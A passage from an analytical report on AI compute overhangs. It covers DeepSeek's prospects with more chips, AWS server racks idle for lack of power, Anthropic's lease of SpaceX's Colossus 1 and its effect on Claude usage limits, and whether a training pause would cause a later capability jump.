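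### What a sudden supply of chips would change first

The following forecast is based on the figures above and assumes that DeepSeek receives 20,000 chips as fast as the H800, along with the power and buildings to run them.

As in the general case in the first section, the number of users would almost certainly change first. DeepSeek could lift its limits within days or weeks of switching the chips on. Research would change next. Mid-sized experiments could start as soon as engineers had connected the chips, and results might follow within a few weeks. Outsiders would see nothing until DeepSeek published the results or used them in a model.

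A more capable model would take longest. At the per-chip speed of V3's training, 20,000 chips could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in about 16 days. A two-month run would reach about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.4 times V4-Pro's compute. At the worked example's usual pace, that increase equals about six months of progress, which is roughly DeepSeek's present lag. But preparation, later training and testing also take time, so the model might appear half a year after the chips, and the leaders' models would have improved by then.

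DeepSeek's unused methods would add less. If the V4.1 recipe still needs only 45% of the operations at V4-Pro's size, scaling it up would increase effective compute a further 2.2-fold, equivalent to about four months of progress. DeepSeek could get that gain with the chips it already has, possibly with V4.1-Pro.

The kind of chip also matters. DeepSeek could use H200s for training immediately with its existing software. It would first use more Ascend chips to serve users, which could free Nvidia chips for research or training. DeepSeek might keep those Nvidia chips serving users if demand continues to quadruple every two months, because paying customers could quickly use up the capacity of 20,000 chips. However, it has raised about 150 billion yuan this year and reportedly plans to spend the largest share on its own gigawatt-scale data centre, so it may not have to choose between serving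 customers and developing models for long.

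## Amazon's servers waiting for electricity

DeepSeek is short of chips, while some of the largest American companies have chips but not enough electricity to run them. The clearest public case is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, including AI developers.

In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal AWS emails from August. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 server racks in August and about $3 billion worth in each following month. Each rack is a tall cabinet of computers with 72 GPUs. According to Infobae's summary of the report, some AWS sites had room for more racks but too little power to run them, so finished racks waited in warehouses. One team had no "clear forecasted path" for installing its incoming racks, according to an email quoted in TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down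 to real shortages*.

AWS used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership sooner, even if the site isn't ready. This ties up money, but it secures hardware that Amazon's rivals also want.

Amazon replied that keeping finished hardware close to where it will be installed was "best business practice". The company says it has systems to track the equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. Amazon denied that AWS lacked an overall deployment plan, but did not say how much equipment was idle or for how long.

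The $5 billion and $3 billion figures are the value of expected deliveries, not of idle chips. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* (2026) makes this distinction, but TecnoAndroid's *Amazon compra rack NVIDIA GB300 ma manca l'energia per accenderli* describes the August racks as already delivered. The number of idle racks also depends on their average wait, which nobody outside Amazon knows. If $3 billion worth arrives every month, an average wait of three months would leave about $9 billion worth in warehouses at any time, while an average wait of two weeks would leave about $1.4 billion worth.

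### From dollars to megawatts

To convert these sums into computing capacity, we need the price of a rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* gives Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $4 million. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) puts it at just under $5 million, based on recent purchase orders, and mentions media estimates of $6 million to $6.5 million. Those orders were small, and Data Gravity expects the largest buyers to pay less, so $4 million is probably the best figure for Amazon. A full rack needs up to 142 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*.

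| Price of a rack | Racks for $5 billion | GPUs | Power for the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 1,250 | 90,000 | 178 megawatts |
| $5 million | 1,000 | 72,000 | 142 megawatts |
| $6.25 million | 800 | 57,600 | 114 megawatts |

The last column leaves out the electricity that the data centre uses for cooling, storage and the network between racks. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPUs use about 40% of a leading AI data centre's peak power. Each GPU in these racks can draw 1.4 kilowatts, so 90,000 of them can draw 126 megawatts. At a 40% share, the whole site would need about 315 megawatts.

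At $4 million a rack, the later deliveries of $3 billion a month come to 750 racks a month, which need up to 107 megawatts. A year of such deliveries would need about 1.3 gigawatts for the racks alone. AWS has to add power at this rate just to keep its queue of racks from growing. For comparison, all the data centres OpenAI rented at the end of 2025 had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

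Amazon will soon need more electricity. In August AWS and Nvidia announced plans to install two million additional GPUs in 2027 and 2028. Their racks would need almost 4 gigawatts at the GB300's power draw, but newer racks draw more. TechRadar's *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees* points out that neither company has explained what it counts as a GPU. Nvidia has at times counted each piece of silicon in a package as a separate GPU. If it did so here, the number of packages would be much smaller than two million.

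The August racks' 90,000 GB300 GPUs equal about 225,000 H100s, because each does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If they all worked together at 35 to 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP, Forethought's figure for today's largest training runs, in about two weeks. AWS would probably rent many of them to customers for inference instead.

### What has to happen before a rack can run

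Getting power to the site usually takes longest. The operator applies to the local utility, which checks whether its lines can carry the extra load and may have to build new ones. Semafor's *US data centers sit dark as electrification lags* (2025) reports that one California facility had been waiting six years for power, and that an energy company estimated large data centres could take up to seven years to come online. The site also needs transformers, which reduce the transmission line's high voltage to a level the building can use. Factories make the largest ones to order, so a late transformer can delay a site even after its power line and building are finished.

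Construction can go on at the same time, but it is also slow. Epoch AI estimated that a large data centre takes one to two years to build. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs infrastructure at AWS, reportedly told his staff that projects in West Texas take two or three years. Plumbers and electricians are so scarce there that Amazon will have to build housing for them near the sites.

Server racks also need cooling, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. A GB300 rack draws about ten times as much power as an ordinary company's server rack. In Lenovo's version, liquid removes 118 kilowatts of heat and air removes another 18. A hall built for air-cooled servers therefore needs pipes, pumps and heat exchangers before it can take these racks, even if it has enough electricity.

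When the racks arrive, technicians connect them to power and coolant, cable them to one another, check for leaks and faulty parts, and run test jobs. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that hardware took about three months to start earning money after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Both figures cover the whole process, and there is little public information on how long cooling, networking and testing take separately.

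Installing chips takes weeks or months once a site is ready, but preparing the site takes years. If a company orders chips to arrive on the planned opening date and the grid connection comes a year late, the chips sit in a warehouse for that year. Ordering later would avoid this, but the company might then have power and no chips.

### Chips sold and chips running

Even without a power shortage, some chips are always on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to get from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six.

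CoreWeave's figures seem to support the shorter delay, but they leave out any time between Nvidia recording a sale and the cloud company receiving the hardware. Nvidia may record the sale first, for example when it sells to a manufacturer that builds the servers.

The gap is this large because the stock of chips is growing so fast. If the stock grows g-fold a year and each chip takes t years to start working, then

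share of sold chips that are running = g^(−t)

The stock of AI chips about tripled in 2025. At that growth rate, if chips start running three months after they are sold, 76% of all the chips ever sold are running. With a six-month delay, 58% are. These shares are close to Epoch AI's 80% and 60%. So even if every installation went to plan, a three-month delay would leave about a fifth to a quarter of the chips idle. A lengthening delay would be a better sign of a power shortage than the presence of idle chips.

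Suppose a power shortage had doubled the delay from one quarter to two by the end of 2025, and then ended all at once. The number of running chips would jump by a third, from 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents. The unpowered GPUs would therefore have hidden about three months of growth in compute at the 2025 rate. By comparison, the two-year freeze in the first section ended with a 16-fold jump.

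### How many chips are idle

The largest estimate comes from Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI boom. In September he said that $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips across the industry could be in storage or without power, according to Infobae.

Nvidia's sales give a rough check on this. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, up 21% from the previous quarter and 110% from a year earlier, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). These growth rates imply that, at the time of Zitron's estimate, $200 billion was about eight months of Nvidia's data-centre sales and $300 billion was more than a year's. Including other companies' chips would shorten both periods somewhat.

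The lower figure could be right, since it implies a delay only a little longer than the two quarters in Epoch AI's slower case. But with a normal delay of one quarter, about $90 billion of Nvidia hardware would have been waiting even without a shortage, so a shortage would account for less than $110 billion of the $200 billion. The upper figure looks too high, because Nvidia first shipped its newest racks, called Rubin, in volume in the quarter to October, and some were already running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle by mid-November.

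Other large numbers in the news measure expected shortfalls in power and construction. Singh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that US data-centre developers will be 32 gigawatts, or 34%, short of the power they need through 2028. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-centre capacity may get built in the near term. Neither figure can be converted into a count of stored chips, because buyers who see a shortage coming may order fewer chips.

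Buyers do not always foresee the shortage, though. First-time developers are building almost half of the planned US data-centre capacity. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chipmakers are each counting on large orders from the same few customers, while there is a limit to how fast anyone can build data centres.

Zitron explains the Amazon deliveries more suspiciously, accusing Nvidia of "channel stuffing", or pushing customers to take more than they need so that sales look higher. TechRadar advises a good deal of caution about this theory. Amazon does seem to have customers for the capacity. AWS revenue grew 37% in the second quarter of 2026, and its signed contracts for future work reached $496 billion. In July Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that capacity would fall short of demand this year and probably next. He has an incentive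 to tell investors this, so the contracts are stronger evidence of demand than his statement.

Microsoft had this problem before Amazon. PC Gamer's *If Microsoft can't source enough electricity to power all the AI GPUs* described Microsoft as unable to power all the chips it already had, and raised the question of how Amazon would manage. Reports like these show that unpowered GPUs exist, but they don't provide an industry total. Company inventories might help outsiders track one.

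### What waiting does to a chip's value

Chips in storage lose value without earning anything. If $5 billion worth of racks loses its value evenly over five years, each month in storage costs about $83 million, or $139 million if the racks lose their value over three years. Amazon can probably bear this for a while, but its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was already negative $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September. Kalyanaraman expects the AI business to keep using more cash than it brings in for another couple of years.

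Old chips have kept their value better than such schedules assume. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said early in 2026 that the company had never retired a server with the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. ServerNews' *AWS* notes that executives have reason to reassure investors that old chips hold their value, and that AWS had cut its A100 prices by a third in 2025. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said customers were renewing rentals of its older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original rate. Rents for the B300, the type of GPU in Amazon's racks, had risen more than 60% since its introduction.

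High rents are consistent with the reports of idle chips, because when many chips have no power, those that do become scarcer and more expensive to rent. Later that month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the preceding weeks. In an oversupply, a company that bought racks early to get ahead of its rivals would have paid for them too soon.

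For AI progress, how much compute a chip delivers from scarce electricity matters more than the price. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled each year from 2023 to 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold, so it got about a third more compute from each watt every year. If that continues, a rack that has waited for a year will deliver about a quarter less compute per megawatt than a new one. Its owner might still install it first, because it is already paid for and a new Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million. But if power is scarce enough, the owner may install the new rack instead, and the old one may never sell its compute at full price or may go to a site with spare power.

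### How the electricity arrives

For chip owners, the availability of electricity matters more than its cost. By Data Gravity's figures, a GB300 rack costs about $5.7 million installed, while five years of electricity for it costs about $1.1 million, even at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Companies can therefore afford to pay extra to get power sooner, and they have several ways to try.

One way to start a data centre before the utility finishes its lines is to generate electricity on site, usually by burning natural gas in turbines. But turbines are also in short supply, and a gas plant needs a pipeline and permits. In New Mexico, regulators blocked the pipeline for a planned Oracle data centre called Project Jupiter. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, a legal step that protects it financially if events outside its control delay or cancel the project.

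Another option is a flexible grid connection. A utility needs enough capacity for the busiest hours of the year, such as a hot summer evening, and has capacity to spare most of the rest of the time. If a data centre agrees to cut its use in those hours, the utility may be able to connect it before building new lines. Fifty hours of reduced use is only 0.6% of a year. AI training suits this fairly well because the developer can save the model's state and continue later. Inference is harder to interrupt, though a company may be able to send requests to another region or run on batteries.

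Government decisions can also delay power. In the summer of 2026, the governor of Texas ordered state regulators and the grid operator to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before it could proceed. BloombergNEF estimates that the pause put 49.8 gigawatts of projects at risk, about a fifth of the planned US total, and could cost more than $8 billion by early 2027, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*.

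A pause like this is the most likely source of a sudden release because it could end for many projects at once. But even if the approvals came in a single week, the new capacity would probably come online over several years. Some sites would already have buildings and chips, while others would still need years of work, and they would all compete for the same electricians and transformers.

Most other shortages end one site at a time. A site's power supply can rise by hundreds of megawatts the day its substation starts up, but this happens in different months at different sites, so the worldwide supply should rise fairly smoothly. The 225,000 H100-equivalents that Amazon expected in August are only about 1.4% of the 16 million that may have been running worldwide at the end of 2025.

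The step can be much larger for a single AI developer. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Anthropic had a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If AWS had put the August racks in one place and rented them all to Anthropic, Anthropic's computing power would have risen by about a fifth almost at once. A developer that can't wait for a new electricity supply can also rent a data centre that already has one, as Anthropic did when it leased Colossus 1 from its rival xAI.

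## Anthropic's lease of a rival's data centre

Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, already had electricity, cooling and working chips when Anthropic leased it in May 2026. Its owner, xAI, had built the site for its Grok models and had since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Anthropic gained in weeks computing capacity that would have taken a year or more to build, so the lease shows what changes first when a shortage eases quickly.

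### Rationing before the deal

Anthropic limits how much customers can use its Claude models. Subscribers pay a flat monthly rate and have two usage allowances, one that resets every five hours and one that resets every week. Companies that build Claude into their own software connect through an API (application programming interface), which limits how many tokens they can send and receive each minute.

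In March 2026 Anthropic tried to shift usage away from its busiest hours. It doubled the limits at quiet times until 28 March, according to PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers*. It also made the five-hour allowances run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude's Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* quotes the company's estimate that about 7% of users would reach limits they had not reached before, even after "a lot of efficiency wins". This is a small example of hidden progress, because Anthropic was apparently getting more answers out of each chip but its customers noticed the tighter limits.

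The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reported that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was growing at an 80-fold pace, according to Amodei, its chief executive. Annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in the spring. Much of the demand came from Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. The average developer using it ran it for at least 20 hours a week. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) described Anthropic as struggling to meet developers' needs, imposing aggressive caps and shifting towards charging by use.

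### What changed in May

On 6 May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, gaining more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". In the same announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on the paid plans, ended the peak-hour reduction for the Pro and Max plans, and raised the API limits for the Claude Opus models. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists the API limits for four tiers of customer.

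| Tier | Input tokens a minute, before | After | Increase | Output tokens a minute, before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 16.7× | 8,000 | 80,000 | 10× |
| 2 | 450,000 | 2,000,000 | 4.4× | 90,000 | 200,000 | 2.2× |
| 3 | 800,000 | 5,000,000 | 6.3× | 160,000 | 400,000 | 2.5× |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 5× | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2× |

Input limits rose more than output limits in every tier. One likely reason is that a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time, so input uses the chips more efficiently.

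These increases are much larger than the increase in Anthropic's computing power. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, while Anthropic had a little over a million at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's computing power was growing fourfold a year, it had reached about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by May, and Colossus 1 added just under a fifth, or about six weeks of growth at that rate. The API limits could rise by much more because most customers presumably stay well below theirs most of the time.

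The new limits also took effect on the day of the announcement, when Anthropic expected the chips to arrive over the following weeks. The company credited other recent compute deals too, including one with Amazon for nearly a gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026. We therefore can't determine from the table how much of the increase came from Colossus 1, but it shows how quickly a developer can pass new capacity on to its customers once it is confident that the chips are coming.

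### How soon demand caught up

A week later, on 13 May, Anthropic also raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% for subscribers on most paid plans, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). The increase was supposed to be temporary, but Anthropic kept extending it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code users keep 50% higher limits until July 19* (2026) reported an end date of 19 July, which the company soon moved to 19 August and then to the middle of September.

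On 14 September Anthropic replaced the promotion, which had raised the standard limits by 50%, with a permanent increase of 25%. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported this as a rise, but it cut the summer's allowance by about 17%, a figure Anthropic gave in its own announcement. Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the announcement several times to see that it was bad news.

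The simplest interpretation is that demand began to absorb the extra capacity after about four months. Revenue growth supports this. Anthropic's revenue grew 145% in the second quarter and another 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Third-quarter revenue was therefore about 3.6 times first-quarter revenue, and a fifth more computing power could not have supported that much growth for long. Anthropic also needed a lot of other new capacity, more efficient models or higher revenue per chip, and probably all three.

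But subscription limits are an imperfect measure of how short of chips Anthropic is. Subscribers pay nothing extra for using more tokens, so Anthropic has a reason to restrict heavy users even when it has chips to spare. It also cut the price of Opus by 20% in September, which suggests it was not desperate to reduce demand, though OpenAI's fivefold price cut in July may have pushed it to do so. Weekly limits were still higher in the autumn than before May. The shortage had eased, but Anthropic kept buying as much compute as it could.

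Most of that buying is on a much larger scale than Colossus 1. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter and was its largest operating expense, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The June terms of its SpaceX deal alone set payments at $1.25 billion a month. The October terms raise them to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

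### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

Musk's company rented 220,000 scarce chips to a competitor. Musk explained that the company had already moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX's prospectus for its public share sale is consistent with this. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) puts Grok 5's training at Colossus 2, and another, quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, describes the lease as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity".

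The capacity may have gone unused because SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to other sites. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, cites unnamed people who said that SpaceX had hoped to train its best models on Colossus 1 and two other sites together. The sites are more than ten miles apart, and the engineers ran into delays in the connections between them, made worse by an ageing network. The distance should matter little, because light crosses ten miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond. The delays are more likely to come from links that carry too little data.

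Colossus 1 also contains several generations of chips. In ordinary large-scale training, each chip processes its share of a batch and then waits for the others to finish, so the slowest chips set the pace. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites the broker Mirae Asset's estimate that the site has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 much faster GB200s. According to the same report, xAI was using only 11% of its chips' theoretical speed, while Meta and Google typically reach 40% or more.

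The mixture of chips can explain only a small part of that gap. The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast. If every GB200 ran at an H100's speed, the site would lose 30,000 of its 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 12%. Engineers could reduce that loss by giving the faster chips more work. If the 11% figure is right, most of the waste came from the network, the software or idle chips.

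None of this matters much for inference. Each running copy of a model uses a small group of chips that doesn't have to synchronise with the rest of the data centre, so Anthropic could run one copy on H100s and another on GB200s. SpaceX's technical trouble is compatible with the idea that it had surplus capacity, although *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the two explanations. A data centre that is surplus for a company that wants to train models can still be extremely useful to one with more customers than it can serve.

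### How easily compute changes hands

SpaceX told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. SpaceX had an interest in saying this, because it was arguing that it did not depend on the contract, but the speed of the original transfer supports the claim. Anthropic needed no new power line or building, and it already ran its models on Nvidia chips. It also has software that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A developer whose software ran on only one kind of chip would have fewer data centres to choose from.

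Anthropic paid a high price to get computing capacity quickly. The June terms set a price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, including some at Colossus 2, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour. Mirae Asset had estimated from normal rental prices that Colossus 1 could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, or about $2.60 to $3.10 per GPU-hour. The newer chips at Colossus 2 explain some of the difference, but Epoch AI also thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

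Anthropic could lose this capacity almost as quickly as it gained it, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Musk has said SpaceX might need the compute back if compute becomes very scarce, and Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude Code rate limits after deal with SpaceX* quotes him reserving the right to reclaim it if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, according to Infobae, which makes them a safer basis for planning a long training run.

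A lease like this adds no chips to the world's supply, but it increases the amount of useful work done if the owner was using the chips poorly, as SpaceX apparently was. Outside observers therefore can't reliably predict how many chips a developer could have next month from how many it has today.

How much more compute developers could gain through such leases depends on how much of the world's supply they don't already use. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had roughly 20 to 30%, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, at least 8 million were used for something else, which is about 27 times the capacity of Colossus 1.

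Those chips are already in use, many of them for choosing which posts and advertisements people see, running freely available models or serving cloud companies' customers. A leading developer can outbid some of these users but would have to pay more and more to displace the rest. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

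This reserve is also shrinking. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the industry makes and installs chips. A developer short of compute in 2026 can sign a contract for more, but one with a similar shortage in 2031 might have to wait for new factories and power stations.

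### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

The May changes let customers make more use of the models they already had. It is harder to establish whether the new chips also allowed Anthropic to release a model it had been holding back. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, but allowed only a limited group of organisations to use it. In June it released another new model, Claude Fable 5. The lease came between these two events, which suggests, but does not establish, that Anthropic had lacked the chips to serve a better model until SpaceX provided them.

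Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview in April for safety reasons. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company wanted organisations responsible for important software to use it for defence first. Restricting who could use the model fits that explanation, because a developer that is only short of chips can charge a high price or set low usage limits and still sell to anyone, as Anthropic was already doing with its other models. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to release new models quickly. By the time it published its prospectus in October, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its quarterly revenue.

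A shortage of chips could still have been a second reason. In April Anthropic could not fully serve the models it had already released, and larger models usually need more compute for each answer. A company may also prefer citing safety to admitting that it has too few chips. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that too little compute would endanger its ability to train and offer models, and that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors.

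The safety explanation is therefore the stronger one for Mythos Preview, although it rests partly on Anthropic's own account. There is less evidence about Fable 5. The lease announcement mentions neither model and says the capacity will help Pro and Max subscribers. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add GB200s at Colossus 2 throughout June, and The Deep Dive reports that the compute would go mainly to inference for subscribers. More inference capacity would have made any new model easier to launch. But Anthropic could equally have released Fable 5 in June because it had only then finished training the model or testing its safeguards, and the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

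### How many copies the chips can run

If Anthropic had been waiting only for chips, it could have put a finished model in front of a very large number of users almost at once. A standard approximation shows why. Let N be the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens in its training text. By the rule used earlier for DeepSeek's models, training takes about 6ND operations. Running the finished model takes only about 2N operations per token, because the chip multiplies and adds once for each parameter and doesn't have to work out how to adjust it. The number of tokens that the same chips could process in the same time is therefore

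6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The size of the model cancels out. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days and then uses all the chips for inference, the chips could ideally process 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. They could run about 116,000 copies, if one copy means one continuous stream of 50 tokens a second.

This is far more than the 1,250 copies of GPT-4 in the first section. That estimate allowed eight GPUs for each copy, but a group of eight can serve many conversations at once. About 90 conversations per group would account for the difference.

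Real output is lower, mainly because of memory. To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory, and that often takes longer than the arithmetic. The chip can use each fetch to write the next token of many conversations at once, but each conversation's KV cache also takes up memory, which limits how many fit. During training, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it fetches the parameters, so it spends much less of its time waiting.

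The table shows the ideal number of copies, and the number if inference uses the chips only a quarter as efficiently as training did. The quarter is illustrative, not measured. The second and third rows use the amounts of text that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash on, but keep the 90 days.

| Training text (tokens) | Ideal copies | Copies at a quarter of the efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 116,000 | 29,000 |
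| 33 trillion | 255,000 | 64,000 |
| 45 trillion | 347,000 | 87,000 |

The number of copies falls further if an agent such as Claude Code reads nine tokens for each one it writes and the software can't reuse any earlier work. Only a tenth of the processed tokens are then output, which cuts 116,000 copies to 11,600. Long texts also need operations that the 2N rule leaves out. Demand varies through the day too, and the busy hours caused the limits in March. A developer with enough chips for a weekday morning has too many at night, unless it can use them for research or other work that can wait.

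The same method gives rough figures for Colossus 1. If the site's chips reached 40% of their top speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days would use about a ninth of them. If that run trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the whole site could ideally run about 1.1 million copies of the model, or about 270,000 at a quarter of the efficiency. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, and a smaller model would allow more copies.

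## Whether a pause in training leads to a later jump

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in 2026 for safety reasons, although it had enough chips to continue. Some people want governments to order a much longer pause. A common objection is that progress would build up during a deliberate pause, just as it can during a physical shortage. Factories would keep making chips, researchers would keep finding better methods, and developers would use all the new chips and methods at once when the pause ended.

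Sam Altman gave an influential version of this argument in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He argued that an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang", so the first AGI would have less spare hardware to expand into, and people would have more time to make its successors safe. The passage is about when AGI arrives, but it implies that waiting is risky because spare hardware builds up.

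### Full recovery, no recovery and the range between

In *Cruxes for overhang*, written for AI Impacts in 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves capability permanently two years behind its old path. In the second, developers return to an underlying trend as soon as they are allowed to. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

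One way to judge whether a pause would lead to a later jump is to imagine a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute is most of what matters, and a developer with enough chips can catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the research and practice of the years in between were essential, and chips alone can't replace them.

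The range between the two models can be written as a formula. Suppose that training compute normally grows g-fold a year, the pause lasts t years, and developers recover a share k of the lost growth when it ends, measured on a logarithmic scale. Then

jump = g^(k × t)

Training compute stays below its old path by a factor of g^((1 − k) × t). The table uses g = 4, the yearly growth from the worked example.

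| Share recovered (k) | Jump after two weeks | Jump after two years | Jump after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 4 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 16 | 1,024 |

The value of k also determines what a pause achieves. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 16 times today's training compute, which developers would normally reach in two years. For simplicity, assume algorithms stay the same and the whole jump comes on the day a two-year pause ends.

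| Case | Years until the dangerous level | Years with models between today's level and that one |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2 | 2 |
| Pause, k = 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Pause, k = 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Pause, k = 1 | 2 | 0 |

In general, the pause delays the dangerous level by (1 − k) × t years and removes k × t years of experience with intermediate models. With full recovery (k = 1), the pause in this example neither delays nor hastens the dangerous level, but it removes two years in which safety researchers could have studied those models and governments could have adapted to them. If the dangerous level were only one year away, a two-year pause would delay it by a year even with full recovery.

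### What determines the share that developers recover

A pause of a few months would hardly change chip supply. Chip factories and data centres take so long to build that most of the next year's capacity is already under construction. In a longer pause, supply would depend on demand for chips. Final training runs seem to use only a small share of OpenAI's compute, and customers would keep using existing models. Limiting only the largest runs would therefore leave most of the demand in place, while banning all AI development would remove far more of it.

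Even when chips are plentiful, though, they are not always ready for a large training run. After two years they would be serving customers, often under long contracts, and they might be spread across many places. SpaceX had trouble joining sites only ten miles apart, which suggests that scattered chips could slow a developer down considerably.

Research could also continue under a limit on large training runs, though a shortage of compute for experiments would slow it. Stein-Perlman doubts that laboratories would find better algorithms faster if they stopped scaling up, because staff can't easily switch from scaling to algorithm research and some improvements only become worthwhile at larger scale.

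Developers would also lack practice with intermediate runs, as they would after any freeze. They could do those runs first, but this would take months and make the recovery more gradual.

A pause would also interrupt several feedback loops that Stein-Perlman lists. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for larger runs. They also attract investors and talented staff, produce useful data from their users, and help with research. Their help with research has become much more important since 2023. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day on AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). In a long pause, researchers would keep the agents they had but would not get better ones. Stein-Perlman concludes that full recovery is less realistic than the simple catch-up model suggests. One loop slows progress, because frightening new capabilities can put people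 off AI, and a pause would postpone those capabilities too.

The last factor is how the pause ends. If a limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, the stored compute makes no difference. A limit might end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or the government repeals it after a rival country's breakthrough. If developers instead take s years to recover, training compute grows g^(1 + kt/s)-fold a year during the recovery. After a two-year pause with k = 0.5, that means eightfold growth a year if the recovery takes two years, or eightfold growth in six months if it takes six months. Governments can influence s by how they lift a limit.

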